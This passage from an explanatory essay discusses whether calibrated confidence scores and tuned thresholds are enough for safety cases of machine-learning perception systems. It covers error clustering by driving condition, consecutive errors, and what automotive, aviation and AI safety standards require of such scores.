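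Valentin (2022) makes the same distinction in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a thesis whose main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. Valentin shows a prediction that is perfectly calibrated over all inputs together but not at particular input values, and proposes that certification include a calibration test within subgroups of inputs.

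Risk analysts face this problem whenever they combine probabilities. Dong and colleagues use *fault trees*, diagrams of how component failures lead to a system failure. When two failures must happen together, the simplest calculation is to multiply their probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. In the fog example, multiplying the overall error rate by the sensor's average miss rate also gives 5 instead of 17.

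### Can a tuned threshold replace calibration?

A developer with enough checked outputs might say that calibration is unnecessary because a threshold chosen on test data works just as well. With score C, any threshold above 0.95 and up to 0.999 gives a total cost of 328. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* proves that if the success rate never falls as confidence rises, some threshold on the original score does as well as recalibration. In the real case of ADNEX, the costs imply a threshold of 10%, but the threshold with the lowest cost on the test data was 6%, as expected from a model whose probabilities are too low.

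This argument is sound for a limit on accepted errors or a single fixed cost, but it is weaker when the cost varies between outputs. If a wrong output costs 8 in some cases and 100 in others, the thresholds on a calibrated score follow directly from the costs and are 0.875 and 0.99. With an uncalibrated score, the developer has to find a separate threshold for each cost, which requires knowing the success rate at each level of confidence. Anyone who knows those rates can recalibrate the score. According to the same paper, the two methods take equal effort because both rely on the calibration curve, and recalibration also works when the curve goes up and down.

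Tuning the threshold does not help a program that uses the probability itself. Like recalibration, it also leaves the grouping loss unchanged.

### Is it enough to know the risk?

The opposite objection is that calibration is enough. If the stated risk is accurate, people can decide whether to accept it, and they are not misled by a system whose 10% error rate is disclosed.

This is a good argument about whether to use a system at all. With score A, an operator can see that accepting everything leads to a smaller total loss than the fallback if the loss per error is 8 (800 against 1,000), and a larger one if it is 12 (1,200 against 1,000). An overconfident score could lead the operator to the wrong choice. But score A is constant, so it adds no information to the measured error rate, and the operator could make the same choice from that rate alone.

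Knowing that 10% of outputs are wrong also doesn't reduce the error rate to 3%. For the user with a fallback, knowing which outputs are risky would reduce the loss from 800 to 328.

Someone who defends calibration could ask for it within subgroups, such as each kind of weather. That requirement is much better, but asking for it means admitting that an overall calibration error of zero isn't enough.

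### Conditions and runs that averages hide

A more serious objection is that both properties can hold overall while errors are concentrated in one driving condition. Suppose that 50 of the 800 outputs that score B accepts come from driving into low sun, and that these include 12 of the 16 accepted errors. The error rate is then 24% in low sun and 0.5% otherwise. B is still calibrated overall, with an AUROC of 0.856, and meets the 3% limit. But someone who drives home into the sunset every day would face the 24% error rate on a far larger share of outputs than in the test.

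Consecutive errors are another problem because, as Burton points out, they can be harder to detect than isolated ones, which later processing may filter out. His example requirement for pedestrian detection therefore covers any sequence of $N$ images, not each image separately.

Suppose that 2% of a camera's accepted detections are wrong and the car reacts only to errors that last three images in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that three given images are all wrong is $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million. If each error instead has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, the chance is $0.02 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.016$, about 2,000 times as high. The calibration error, AUROC and accepted-error rate can be the same in both cases because none of them depends on the order of the outputs.

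The objection is correct, but it applies equally to a measured error rate and any other average. The best response is to measure the same things separately in each operating condition, and to measure whole sequences where sequences cause the harm. This takes much more data, because supporting a 3% limit on the error rate requires about 100 error-free checked outputs, so ten conditions would require about 1,000 even if the system made no mistakes.

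Developers also have to know which conditions to separate. Rueß and Burton stress that nobody can fully specify an open environment such as a public road, and that it may change once the system is in use. Bloomfield and colleagues include templates for "argument defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail. Developers should include untested operating conditions among these defeaters and say how the system would detect them.

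### What standards ask of confidence scores

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions, which according to Burton are usually random hardware faults or systematic errors in the system, its hardware or its software. A network that runs as designed and gives a wrong answer with confidence 0.999 doesn't fit that description well. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers hazards from the limits of what a system can do. It requires quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets for each safety goal, so it is closest to the claim about a measured error rate. Burton suggests calibration as one guarantee a developer could give.

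The final draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) lists "confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification" in its table of contents, among measures for training a model. That entry is in an informative annex, which gives guidance and not requirements. Another informative annex covers performance metrics, and the clause on deriving safety requirements has a part on metrics and threshold design. No heading mentions discrimination between correct and wrong outputs. ISO describes the standard's scope as setting out properties that can support a safety claim, without concentrating on the details of particular AI methods.

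The more general technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report has one clause on choosing AI metrics and another on detection mechanisms for switching; a confidence score could serve as one. Its stated purpose is to make developers aware of properties, risks and available methods. No heading in these two documents mentions a maximum calibration error, a minimum AUROC or a limit on accepted errors, and the right figures would depend on the system.

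Valentin's thesis describes European and US aviation regulators' work on machine learning up to 2022. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first guidance had four main parts: analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process and its data, explainability, and reduction of safety risks. Calibration and discrimination were not among them. A US Federal Aviation Administration report used experiments to evaluate the performance of a network that guides small aircraft onto a runway with one camera. The network estimated its own uncertainty as well as the aircraft's position.

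UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, but prescribes no overall design process and few specific methods. Under the scope ANSI publishes for the 2023 edition, the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add items to the standard's lists. A developer could therefore offer a low calibration error as evidence that a monitor catches errors, and the assessor would have to notice that score A also has a low calibration error.
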